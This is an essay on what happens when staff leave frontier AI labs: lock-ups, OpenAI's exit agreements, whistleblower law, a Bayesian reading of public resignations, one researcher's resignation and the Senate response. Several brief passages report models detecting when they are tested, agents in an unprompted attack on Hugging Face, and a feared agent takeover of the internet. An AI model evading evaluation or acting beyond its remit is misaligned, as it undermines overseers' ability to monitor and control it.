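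Anthropic employees cannot yet sell all their shares. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that insiders still had billions of shares under lock-up, a temporary ban on selling after a listing. An unusual rule let employees sell part of their holdings immediately, according to Märkische Oderzeitung's *Anthropic-Börsengang* (2026). Anthropic's amended filing set later dates on which more restricted shares could become eligible for sale, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026). Waiting to sell is risky, as employees of the chipmaker Cerebras found. It had listed about six months earlier, and the fall in its shares hurt employees who kept theirs, according to Pau in *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees*.

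Employees who resign after the listing still lose their unvested shares. Jacob Coxon gave up equity when he left Anthropic shortly before the listing. In general, the financial cost of leaving has fallen most for people who joined early and have vested most of their shares. This group probably includes many of those who joined for the mission, since Anthropic had little else to offer in its first years. Newer recruits have more left to vest and, if Amodei's reported worry is right, more often came for the money. The people who can now best afford to leave may therefore be the most likely to object to what the company does.

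Money and mission do not always conflict, though. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) distinguishes effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their careers and donations, from staff hoping to profit from the listing. But an effective altruist who plans to donate her shares also has a good reason to wait until they vest. Fore reports that Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares.

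*Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* (Palazzolo) raised the question on the day of the listing, and it is too early to answer it. Any wave of departures will be hard to interpret, because people who have just become rich also retire, travel and start companies. The timing should help, since people who leave because they can afford to should go around the dates when their shares vest or become saleable, whatever the company has done, while people who leave over a broken commitment should go after the breach.

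### Three contracts that bind leavers

A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism of a former employer, usually even when the criticism is true. Companies often ask for one in return for severance pay. People who have signed can still praise the company, so these agreements shrink the public record and bias it in the company's favour. If an agreement also forbids people to mention that it exists, outsiders cannot correct for the bias.

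A confidentiality agreement restricts sharing information, whether the person sharing it is praising or criticizing the company. Most technology workers sign one when they start, and it still applies after they leave. A former employee may say that she lost trust in her managers but may not quote the memo that made her lose it, so her complaint sounds vague even if it is well founded. Labs have good reasons for these agreements, since publishing a training method helps competitors and publishing a security flaw helps attackers.

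Kokotajlo publicly criticized OpenAI in June 2024, but Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found only one specific complaint from him in the press coverage, that "some employees believed" Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer suggested that agreements with OpenAI might have kept him and others from saying more. That may be true, but we would also expect people to be vague if they had nothing more specific to tell.

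Few technology workers have publicly defied their nondisclosure agreements. Katyal's *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* describes Christopher Wylie as one of the first to risk liability by doing so. He revealed how the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested Facebook profiles, and federal inquiries followed. An American statute protects people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to the government or a lawyer, but only when they do so to report a suspected violation of law.

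Google DeepMind reportedly uses non-compete clauses, but whether a lab can do so depends on local law. California enforces almost none of them, so staff at OpenAI's and Anthropic's headquarters there are free to join competitors. DeepMind is based in London, and English courts will enforce a non-compete that is no wider than the employer reasonably needs. DeepMind keeps paying the researchers it holds back, so they mostly lose time, which matters because a year away from the field can make someone's knowledge obsolete.

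A non-compete can discourage speech without directly forbidding it, because someone who depends on a former employer for a year's pay has a reason to say little until the payments end. Non-competes also slow the spread of know-how to rivals. They may still let people join a university or a safety nonprofit at once, which would favour the departures that spread capabilities least.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

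OpenAI paid staff largely in units that entitled them to a share of its profits. Employees could sell vested units only at tender offers, which are sales the company arranges from time to time. When they joined, they signed papers requiring them to sign a general release within 60 days of leaving. People who sign a release normally give up legal claims against their employer, but the one OpenAI presented when they left also contained a lifelong ban on criticising the company and a ban on revealing that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign faced a highly unusual penalty, the possible loss of units that had already vested.

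A worker who leaves with $2 million in vested units and $1.5 million in unvested ones ordinarily forfeits the $1.5 million. Under OpenAI's terms, a worker who refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company could forfeit all $3.5 million, even if they had no plans to criticise it.

*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (aysja, 2024) reports that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign permanent non-disparagement terms since at least 2017. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the threat to take away their equity dated from 2019. Both dates may be right, because OpenAI had no for-profit arm before 2019 and so had no profit units to take away.

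Kokotajlo refused to sign when he left in April 2024. TIME puts the equity he stood to lose at about $2 million, and he said it was probably at least 85% of his family's net worth. If both figures are right, losing the equity would have left his family with no more than about $350,000. He took on no new obligations by leaving, but remained bound by the confidentiality terms he had accepted when he joined.

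Vox revealed the agreements on 17 May 2024, three days after Sutskever and Leike resigned. Its reporter Kelsey Piper wrote that "even acknowledging that the NDA exists is a violation of it", as quoted in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Altman apologised the next day. He said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have been in its documents, and that he had not known about it.

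Vox then published the documents. Altman had signed incorporation papers from April 2023 that gave the company broad powers over former employees' units, and Kwon had signed a letter that plainly stated the 60-day condition. OpenAI did not directly explain how the terms had got there without Altman's knowledge, though a signature does not prove that an executive read every clause. In two cases, OpenAI had given departing employees only seven days to sign. When one of them refused and hired a lawyer, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his units and instead warned him that he would be shut out of future tender offers, which would have left him with units he could not sell.

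On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that it also dropped non-disparagement terms from its exit papers and released former staff from existing ones, except where the promise was mutual. That exception may matter more than it seems, because senior people are the most likely to have negotiated mutual terms and tend to know the most. OpenAI also kept control over tender offers. It said that former employees had always been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked and that it did not expect this to change, which is weaker than a promise never to exclude a critic.

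Kokotajlo's departure is the best evidence so far that leaving can force a lab to change. He refused a large sum, documents confirmed what Vox reported, and OpenAI reversed its policy within six days. Kwon said OpenAI's team had noticed the problem about a month earlier, so the company might have fixed it anyway. But it was still using such terms at the end of April and announced the change only after Vox's report.

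The episode is weaker evidence about whether protests over safety succeed. The threat to vested shares alarmed everyone at OpenAI who owned any, including people with no worries about AGI, and honouring those shares cost the company little. Giving the Superalignment team its computing power, by contrast, would have meant taking chips away from products.

If nearly everyone who left OpenAI before May 2024 signed these agreements, we can infer very little from their silence about what they thought of the company. Some outsiders proposed "canaries", public statements by former employees that they were under no secret agreement. Someone who had signed could not truthfully make such a statement, so not making one would hint that a person may have signed, though some people would not post one because they are busy or value their privacy.

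### Anthropic's terms

In the summer of 2024 an Anthropic co-founder said that the company had never tied non-disparagement to vested equity. It had, however, routinely put non-disparagement terms into severance agreements and some contracts outside the United States. He said that this conflicted with Anthropic's mission, that the company was removing the terms, and that people who had signed were free to disclose it. He called some of the old agreements "unclear" about whether people could mention the clause, but a critic who had seen some replied that they clearly forbade it. Either way, the terms were milder than OpenAI's, because Anthropic staff who refused to sign lost severance pay but kept their shares.

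Anthropic has since added a promise about non-disparagement terms to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages severe risks. In the July 2026 version, the company promises not to impose any that could discourage people from publicly raising safety concerns. Any non-disparagement clause it does use must let people raise those concerns and reveal that the clause exists. Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and the company promises to protect them from retaliation.

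The wording still allows a clause that forbids other criticism, such as criticism of a military contract or of how the company treats its staff. The promise also lasts only as long as the policy, and Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026. The whistleblower group AIWI wanted Anthropic to clarify the legal basis for its statement that the law protects internal reports about the policy, and how far that protection extends to contractors and research partners.

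### Legal protection, and dangers that break no law

An employer's promise not to retaliate protects employees most when a court can enforce it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, recommended clear whistleblower protections as a way to learn more than developers choose to disclose. California enacted some protections in autumn 2025 in SB 53, a law on the most capable AI models.

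| | California's SB 53 | EU rules | US AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | In force for breaches of the AI Act since August 2026 | Bill introduced in May 2025 |
| Who has protection | Staff responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks | Employees, former employees, contractors and job applicants | Employees, former employees and contractors |
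| What they can report | Breaches of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | Breaches of the EU's AI Act | Breaches of federal law, security lapses, or failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger |
| To whom | The state attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people in the company | The company or the authorities, and in some cases the public | Regulators, Congress or managers |

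SB 53 forbids developers to use contracts or threats to block these reports, so it overrides confidentiality agreements within its scope, which is narrow. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The special protection does not cover an engineer who sees something alarming but has no responsibility for safety. It also does not cover a resignation letter posted on social media, because the public is not on the list of recipients.

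The EU is more generous on this point. People can go public if they reasonably believe there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or if the authorities fail to act on their report in time. But they have to be reporting a breach of EU law.

The American bill would cover the most cases, because its third category does not require a crime. A bipartisan group of senators led by Chuck Grassley introduced it. Workers who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back and receive double their lost pay, and employers could not make workers sign away these rights. The bill will lapse unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

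Ordinary whistleblower laws cover reports of lawbreaking, but much of what worries lab staff is legal. These laws fit an engineer who finds faked test results much better than they fit David Robinson's complaint about OpenAI's working habits. No law forbids trial and error, and he would have struggled to show that it posed a "specific and substantial" danger.

British law, which applies to DeepMind's London staff, is broader here. It protects a worker who reasonably believes that someone's health or safety is in danger, even if nobody has broken the law, though it sets stricter conditions for going to the press.

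SB 53 also narrows the gap by requiring the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and then follow it. Breaking a commitment in the framework therefore breaks the law, and covered staff can report it. The Superalignment team had no law to invoke when OpenAI failed to give it the computing power it expected. A similar promise in a framework today might be enforceable. But companies may respond by promising less, or by revising a commitment before they break it.

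Anthropic's staff gained another protection when the company went public. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act bars public companies from retaliating against employees who report fraud against shareholders. An employee could use that law if she reported that Anthropic had misled investors about a safety failure, but not if the company had disclosed the danger accurately and carried on.

### Whistleblowers in other industries

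There are too few AI whistleblowers to show what usually happens to them, so Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, looked at other industries. They drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, covering 1978 to 2020 and 15 industries. They spent between 90 minutes and three hours on each case, looking for 58 facts, mainly in interviews and established newspapers. Where a fact was missing in some cases, they gave a range, counting every unknown as a no for the lower end and as a yes for the upper end.

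At least 87% of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied appeared to have a moral motive. Motives were often mixed, since at least a third also had a grudge and 27% had a financial incentive. Because people who speak out have reason to describe themselves as principled, Beri and Baker compared several accounts of each case and looked at colleagues who had known about the wrongdoing and stayed silent. These checks reduce the bias but cannot remove it. The finding that motives were mixed is easier to trust, and it suggests that a lab does not refute a critic by showing that he also quarrelled with his manager.

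Between 57% and 67% of those who spoke out suffered retaliation. In the whole sample, 20–30% were unjustly fired and at least 13% received death threats. Speaking out harmed the careers of 43–57% and helped those of 17–30%. Half made their first report inside the organisation, but at least 83% made their last one outside it. This fits the pattern in AI labs of objecting internally first and going public later.

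Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample is small and contains only famous cases in which the whistleblower got the information out. By the lower count, 17 of the 30 cases involved retaliation, but with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 39% to 73%, even if the focus on famous cases introduced no bias. Retaliation probably makes a case more likely to become famous, because it makes a better story. Ordinary whistleblowers may therefore suffer less retaliation than these did, though they may also achieve less.

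At least 77% of the sample made their reports while still employed, whereas AI researchers who resign publicly have already given up their jobs. They can no longer be fired, but they may still face risks to their contracts, shares and reputation. Skilled AI researchers can also find work more easily than most people in the sample could. But Beri and Baker point out that the AI industry is unusually tight-knit, so a critic may lose friends as well as job offers. Fear of losing social standing was already a deterrent in at least 47% of their cases.

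Beri and Baker's most debatable recommendation is to pay whistleblowers. The American securities regulator gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalty that results from their information, and Beri and Baker suggest that those in AI may need a larger share because they give up such lucrative careers. Only four people in their sample had used a legal process that could have paid them, so the case for rewards rests mainly on economic theory, experiments and the regulator's record.

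A share of the penalty would be unlikely to compensate whistleblowers at frontier labs, who can have millions of dollars at stake. SB 53 offers them no reward, and its maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. A 30% share would be $300,000, far below the $2 million that Kokotajlo put at risk. Matching that would take a penalty of about $6.7 million, and matching a $10 million stake in Anthropic would take about $33 million. Whistleblowers would also receive nothing for reporting a danger that breaks no law, because there would be no penalty to share.

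## What a public resignation tells outsiders

People who give up shares and risk a lawsuit to criticise a lab probably mean what they say, though they can still be wrong. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, shows how much one resignation should change an outsider's view of the lab.

### How much one exit should change a belief

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that a lab is reckless, meaning that it takes risks most safety researchers would condemn if they could see them. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) A 20% chance is the same as odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25, and Bayes' rule is

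new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence at a reckless lab ÷ chance of the evidence at a careful lab)

The news that somebody has left a lab should not change an outsider's estimate of whether the lab is reckless. Even Anthropic seems to lose about 7% of its technical staff a year, so a lab with 1,000 researchers would lose dozens whether it was reckless or careful. The chance of at least one departure is close to 100% in either case, so the odds stay at 0.25.

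Public resignations over safety are more informative, but careful labs have them too, because some employees decide that nobody should build such systems. Suppose a careful lab averages one such resignation a year and a reckless lab averages three. An outsider who hears of one should triple the odds that the lab is reckless, from 0.25 to 0.75, which is a 43% chance.

But the outsider should also count the months without a public resignation. The table shows what the outsider should believe after a full year, if resignations are independent of each other.

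| Public resignations in the year | Chance at a careful lab | Chance at a reckless lab | Belief that the lab is reckless (20% at the start) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 5% | 3% |
| 1 | 37% | 15% | 9% |
| 2 | 18% | 22% | 23% |
| 3 | 6% | 22% | 48% |
| 4 | 2% | 17% | 73% |

A year with only one public resignation should leave outsiders less worried than before, because a reckless lab would probably have had more. People who follow the news are likely to miss this, since journalists report resignations but not the months without any.

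Two things weaken the table's conclusions. If one resignation encourages the next, three in a month are weaker evidence than three unconnected ones. A month without public resignations is reassuring only if staff are free to speak, and before May 2024 OpenAI's contracts prevented many former employees from speaking freely.

### Cost, detail and confirmation

A critic who loses money by speaking is less likely to have a selfish motive. Suppose that half the public resignations at a careful lab come from people with something to gain, such as publicity for a new company, but only a sixth of those at a reckless lab do. Without these people, the careful lab has 0.5 resignations a year and the reckless lab has 2.5. The ratio between the labs rises from 3 to 5, and news of one such resignation raises an outsider's estimate of the chance that the lab is reckless from 20% to 56%. The critic's financial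 loss can't add much more evidence than this, because it doesn't help rule out an honest mistake.

Specific facts can be much stronger evidence if they turn out to be true, because a careful lab will seldom have broken a safety promise. If one in 20 public resignations at the careful lab exposes a real breach, and one in three at the reckless lab does, the ratio is 20 and the outsider's belief rises to 83%. OpenAI's own exit papers gave Kokotajlo's departure this kind of support, though they concerned how the company treated departing employees, not how it handled dangerous models.

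Colleagues who confirm a resigning employee's complaint make it more credible to the extent that they have first-hand knowledge. Two people who read the same memo are good witnesses to what it said, but if both only heard a rumour, the second adds almost nothing. The value of their support also depends on which part of the complaint they confirm.

### What Coxon alleged and what he gave up

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and explained why in seven posts on X. He had worked on pretraining for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly" and that both were racing towards self-improving superintelligence, AI far more capable than people.

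He wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, he thought Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no competitor to be as careful. He also wrote that executives expressed their fears in private but toned them down for the press. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that he thought the companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure it was under, but did not call it fake.

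Coxon told Axios that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares vested (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*). Giving up that equity makes it harder to accuse him of talking up AI to get rich. He still held shares in OpenAI, which could lose value if the industry slowed down. Damage to Anthropic might help OpenAI, but he also accused OpenAI's staff of taking the danger less seriously, so it seems unlikely that he was trying to promote its shares.

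Sources disagree about how long Coxon had been at Anthropic. The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, relays a report that he joined in July, which would mean ten weeks at most, and critics' claim that he had been there six weeks. Coxon's own figure is the most credible because it fits the six months he said employees must wait for their first shares. On any of these figures, he spent most of his three years at OpenAI and had little time to learn how Anthropic makes decisions.

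In the same interview, Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. He worried about what would happen later: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also said that models now routinely detect when someone is testing them, which makes them harder to monitor.

This admission should lower an outsider's estimate that Anthropic is reckless. Suppose 80% of people leaving a careful lab could truthfully say they had seen no such compromise, compared with 40% of those leaving a reckless one. The second figure is fairly high because someone who spends four months in pretraining might well miss a lot. The admission then halves the odds that Anthropic is reckless, so the 56% from the example of a costly resignation falls to 38%. His resignation is therefore much better evidence that he feared the race than that Anthropic had broken a safety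 promise.

Coxon's beliefs before he joined Anthropic also matter. *Who is Jacob Coxon, the ex-Anthropic researcher warning AI could kill us* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that as a schoolboy he read *Superintelligence*, in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that AI could threaten humanity's existence. A person who arrives with that fear needs less provocation to leave. But Coxon had spent three years making models more capable despite it, and a former colleague, Will DePue, remembered him as a "normal researcher". Something evidently changed his mind, possibly the technology rather than his employer.

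### What his colleagues confirmed

Three Anthropic researchers who kept their jobs replied publicly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems behave as intended), wrote "Jacob is correct". Samuel Marks, who leads research on overseeing AI systems, posted in a personal capacity. Joe Benton, a safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Hubinger's and Marks's replies were detailed enough to compare with Coxon's account.

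| Coxon's claim | Reply |
|---|---|
| The people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade | Hubinger and Marks agree that developers think AI could cause extinction. Hubinger puts the chance above 10%, but over the next ten years |
| Senior people express fear in private | Marks says the more senior employees are, the more concerned they tend to be |
| Anthropic keeps going because it is in a race | Marks says companies continue because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors |
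| Neither company is acting responsibly | Hubinger says Anthropic is trying its best |

They supported Coxon on what developers believe and why they carry on, but Hubinger did not accept the accusation of irresponsibility, at least as it applied to Anthropic. Anyone who read only "Jacob is correct" would have missed this disagreement.

Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one, which Coxon could not have established himself. Marks similarly said that researchers had only methods that could "nudge AIs towards better behavior". Coxon's critics could dismiss a pretraining researcher's opinion of safety work, but Hubinger and Marks do that work. They also had something to lose by embarrassing their employer two months before it sold shares to the public. Their statements should probably have influenced outsiders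 more than anything else that came out that week.

Hubinger's 10% deserves less weight. It is one person's guess about something that has never happened, and The Next Web notes that many serious researchers give a far lower figure. Researchers had also made this kind of estimate before. In a 2022 survey that Nolan cites, the typical machine-learning researcher put a 5% chance on AI causing extinction or something similarly bad, and 10% when asked specifically about losing control.

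People who work on safety at Anthropic are also unlikely to be a fair sample. Many of them joined because they already thought AI could be catastrophic, so we would expect them to agree even if they had seen nothing alarming. Cal Newport, a computer scientist, makes a version of this argument in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. He found the colleagues' replies more shocking than the resignation, and he suspects that the labs' leaders and many of their staff are influenced by an ideology in which superintelligence will either save the world or destroy it.

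Newport does not expect agents built on language models to become superintelligent. He thinks it is reasonable to fear only a narrow class of them, those that developers have given hacking tools, few safety checks and days of unsupervised running time. He argues that the labs could stop building these agents with almost no effect on their expected revenue. His explanation fits this summer's attacks on outside companies quite well. His claim about revenue is less convincing, because customers also pay for agents that can work alone for a long time, even if they don't want ones that hack.

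A more cynical explanation is that the labs exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and attract regulation that would protect them from smaller competitors. Axios, in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, replied that dozens of people inside the companies had sounded increasingly frightened in months of conversations, but conceded that the warnings were "impossible to validate or appraise". The cynical explanation doesn't fit Coxon, who lost shares. His loss isn't evidence about the motives of colleagues who stayed, but telling investors that your company has no plan for controlling its product would be an unlikely way to raise its valuation.

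### Reach and evidence

Coxon's first post had more than 100 million views overnight and 169 million by 13 September, by paddo's count. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives 6.1 million views for Jan Leike's resignation post in 2024, and about 1 million in two days for Mrinank Sharma's in February 2026. Coxon's post had roughly 28 times as many views as Leike's. X counts a view each time it displays a post, so the number of people who saw each post is smaller.

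Leike's post was much stronger evidence than Coxon's, because several insiders later backed his complaint about computing power. Yet it did not reach more people, so a post's reach does not necessarily reflect the quality of its evidence.

Geoffrey Hinton had more scientific standing than any of them. A pioneer of neural networks who later won a Nobel prize, he left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the risks of AI. He told the New York Times that he had once thought general AI was decades away but now expected it sooner. Lichtenberg reports that Hinton put the chance of a catastrophe at 10–20%. But Hinton also said Google had acted responsibly, so outsiders learned very little about the lab from his departure, though they did learn about the technology.

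Lichtenberg explains the difference in reach mainly by timing. When Hinton left Google, ChatGPT was five months old and hardly anyone was protesting against data centres. Public opinion turned against data centres in February and March 2026, around the time of Sharma's letter, and by September at least 71% of Americans opposed one in their area. The attack on Hugging Face over the summer had also given people a concrete example of AI agents doing something nobody had asked for. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, includes the attack among the reasons, along with fears about jobs.

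The blogger paddo thinks the decisive difference was that Coxon's colleagues backed him. That is plausible, but their replies came within about a day of a post that was already spreading very quickly. With only one case, nobody can separate the effect of the replies from that of the public's mood.

Opinions can also spread with little evidence through an information cascade, in which people sensibly copy those who spoke before them. Suppose each person has a private hunch about whether AI is dangerous, and hunches are right two times in three. The first two people both say it is dangerous. The third has a hunch that it is safe, but two hunches outweigh one, so she says "dangerous" too. Everyone after her is in the same position, so a thousand people may agree on the basis of two hunches.

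Lichtenberg also cites the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who described an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible to people just because they keep hearing it. This can happen to true claims as easily as to false ones, so the 790,000 likes on Coxon's post are almost no evidence of whether he was right.

Hubinger, Marks and Benton were reporting their own beliefs and, in part, their own work, so they weren't copying in this sense. Borrowing a term from the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, paddo calls their replies a preference cascade, in which people hide an opinion until others reveal that they share it. Outsiders learn something from each new statement, because the speaker already held the opinion. The public reaction to Coxon probably included both copying and a preference cascade, with the informative statements limited to a few people inside the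 labs.

### The objections to Coxon

Coxon's most persuasive critics said he had disclosed nothing. Forlini complained that he gave no examples, documents or emails, and named no project that anyone could shut down. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting" and predicted that general fear would lead to terrible policy. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said Coxon was not blowing the whistle, because he had revealed no private information about either company.

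Forlini's criticism is largely fair. Coxon's posts gave regulators nothing to investigate, and his colleagues' replies were more informative than his warning. But he would have taken a serious legal risk by publishing internal documents, and California's whistleblower law would not have protected him. We would expect vagueness equally from a cautious leaver who had seen something terrible and from one who had seen nothing specific, so it doesn't help outsiders tell them apart. The one benefit Forlini saw was that a warning without proof might make it easier for other researchers to speak.

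She also wrote that Coxon suggested no new legislation. This is slightly overstated, because one of his posts said the remedy might include "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". He did not address the hard parts of any such proposal, which are who should impose the ban, how to check that companies and other countries were obeying it, and what would end it. These omissions weaken his plan more than his warning, because a person can notice a danger without knowing how to remove it.

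His job in pretraining is only a limited reason to discount his account. It gave him little authority to judge safety research, but he was well placed to see how fast the models were improving and how people around him talked about competitors. Outsiders can rely on Hubinger and Marks for the state of safety research.

Other sceptics pointed out that the Wall Street Journal published an exclusive interview with Coxon 18 minutes before his first post, and that three AI policy accounts shared the post within 15 minutes. He had obviously arranged the publicity, as people with something to announce often do, and this has no bearing on whether he is right. But it means the post's early spread was not spontaneous, which is another reason to read little into the view count.

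### What the Senate did

The resignation drew a far stronger political response than earlier ones had. Within about two days, Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, called the risk "scary as hell." Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent on the left, was preparing a bill to pause AI development, though paddo says he had started drafting it before the resignation. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence.

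Cruz was also negotiating a safety bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, writes that Coxon's resignation largely motivated the bill, citing the news site Semafor. The dates make this hard to believe. Semafor's story, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026), appeared on the morning of 10 September, less than two days after Coxon's posts, and reported that senators might introduce the bill as early as the following week. They must have been working on it before he resigned, though his resignation may have made them hurry.

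The negotiators were discussing a duty of care, which would make companies show they were taking reasonable precautions against harm (Rozen, 2026, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*). The draft would also have let the government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Such a law would cover some lawful but dangerous conduct that ordinary whistleblower protections miss.

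The provision on state laws was contentious. On 16 September the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports, Common Cause and other organisations published a letter to the Senate. They cited the summer's incidents and "multiple whistleblower accounts" as reasons to act. They wanted the government to set binding standards and require independent audits, but to leave states free to go further.

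By the end of September the talks had stopped. In *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, Everett and Gold (2026) report that Cruz told them the two parties had not agreed on a bill and the committee could not take one up before the election. The earliest chance was the "lame duck" session, between the November election and the new Congress in January. Newsquawk (2026), a financial news service, relays a report from the political newsletter Punchbowl that the senators had been close to proposing a bill when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. The item does not explain the disagreements, and Anthropic could have objected because the bill was too weak or too strict.

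Congress had passed neither this bill nor a pause by early December. Coxon's resignation had drawn senators' attention to the subject and perhaps created a few weeks of urgency, but it had not led to a new legal duty for any lab.

### Where Amodei's plan differs from Coxon's demands

According to paddo, Dario Amodei told CNN on 13 September that he and Coxon agreed on far more than they disagreed on. In an essay the day before, Amodei had argued that companies must improve AI's capabilities more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits with their governments' help. Third, those governments would try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

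Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for his change of mind: AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and the agents in the Hugging Face attack had acted like a fanatical collective. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet. Both reasons predate Coxon's resignation, and in July more than a thousand lab employees had already asked for government help with pacing. The essay's launch also seems to have been coordinated among four chief executives, which would have been hard to arrange in four days. Coxon probably had more influence on how many people read the essay than on what it recommended.

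Coxon and Amodei agree about the danger but disagree about what to do. Coxon raised the possibility of a temporary ban on improving capabilities, whereas Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Coxon also thought that the final push towards superintelligence should not start "from a private company's Slack". Amodei wants governments involved in his second and third steps, so he and Coxon are closer on who should decide than paddo suggests, although Anthropic sets its own speed until governments act.

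In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but asks why the company that was winning the race, and preparing to sell shares, should be trusted to regulate itself. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX welcomed Amodei's proposal. Their support is encouraging if their companies need to cooperate, but less so if the proposal mostly suits the leading firms. AI-related shares fell worldwide on 14 September. Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) links the fall to the executives' calls for a slowdown, so investors seem to have thought the executives might mean it.

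One promise had led to action by November, when Amodei reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that outside evaluators had begun work at Anthropic. In light of this, paddo's September judgment that agreeing with Coxon had "changed nothing" looks too harsh, though the evaluators were Amodei's idea and Coxon had asked for much more. Amodei also proposed a law covering risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on unrestrained AI self-improvement, and a slower pace for the most advanced models. The limit on self-improvement comes closest to what Coxon wanted.

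Amodei still rejected stopping or pausing, which he called "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great and that companies can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei hardly argues for his assertion that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. This assertion matters a great deal because Hubinger had said in September that Anthropic had no plan yet for the hardest part of the job.

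Coxon's proposal for a temporary ban had no visible effect on OpenAI or Anthropic, and neither stopped building more capable models. OpenAI had begun training one on 28 August, eleven days before he resigned, and told reporters that the model was significantly more powerful than anything the company had released. Anthropic listed its shares ten weeks after his posts, in the largest public offering on record.

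## Open letters and threats to leave together

An employer can usually replace one researcher who resigns, even one whose warning reaches as many people as Jacob Coxon's did, but losing hundreds at once is much worse. A lab that can hire and train 10 specialists a month would need more than six years to replace 750. Employees who act together are also safer than those who act alone, because managers can't dismiss them all without badly damaging the company.

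An open letter is a form of voice, and its signers can keep working whether or not it succeeds. A threat to leave together is a promise of exit unless the employer gives way. It puts more pressure on managers than a letter does, but the people who make it may have to carry it out.

### How signatures spread or stall

Suppose managers will dismiss five of the people who sign a protest letter, picking them at random. If n people sign, each has a 5/n chance of losing their job. Consider a researcher who would lose $400,000 if managers dismissed her, and to whom speaking out is worth $20,000. She signs if

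(5 ÷ n) × $400,000 ≤ $20,000

which is true once n reaches 100. She needs 99 colleagues to go first, and that number is her threshold. A colleague who cares more about the issue, or who could find another job more easily, has a lower threshold.

Whether a letter spreads depends on how these thresholds are distributed. The table describes two invented labs with 100 researchers each.

| Colleagues who must sign first | Researchers at Lab A | Researchers at Lab B |
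|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 15 | 20 | 20 |
| 20 | 0 | 5 |
| 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 60 | 35 | 35 |
| **Final number of signers** | **100** | **10** |

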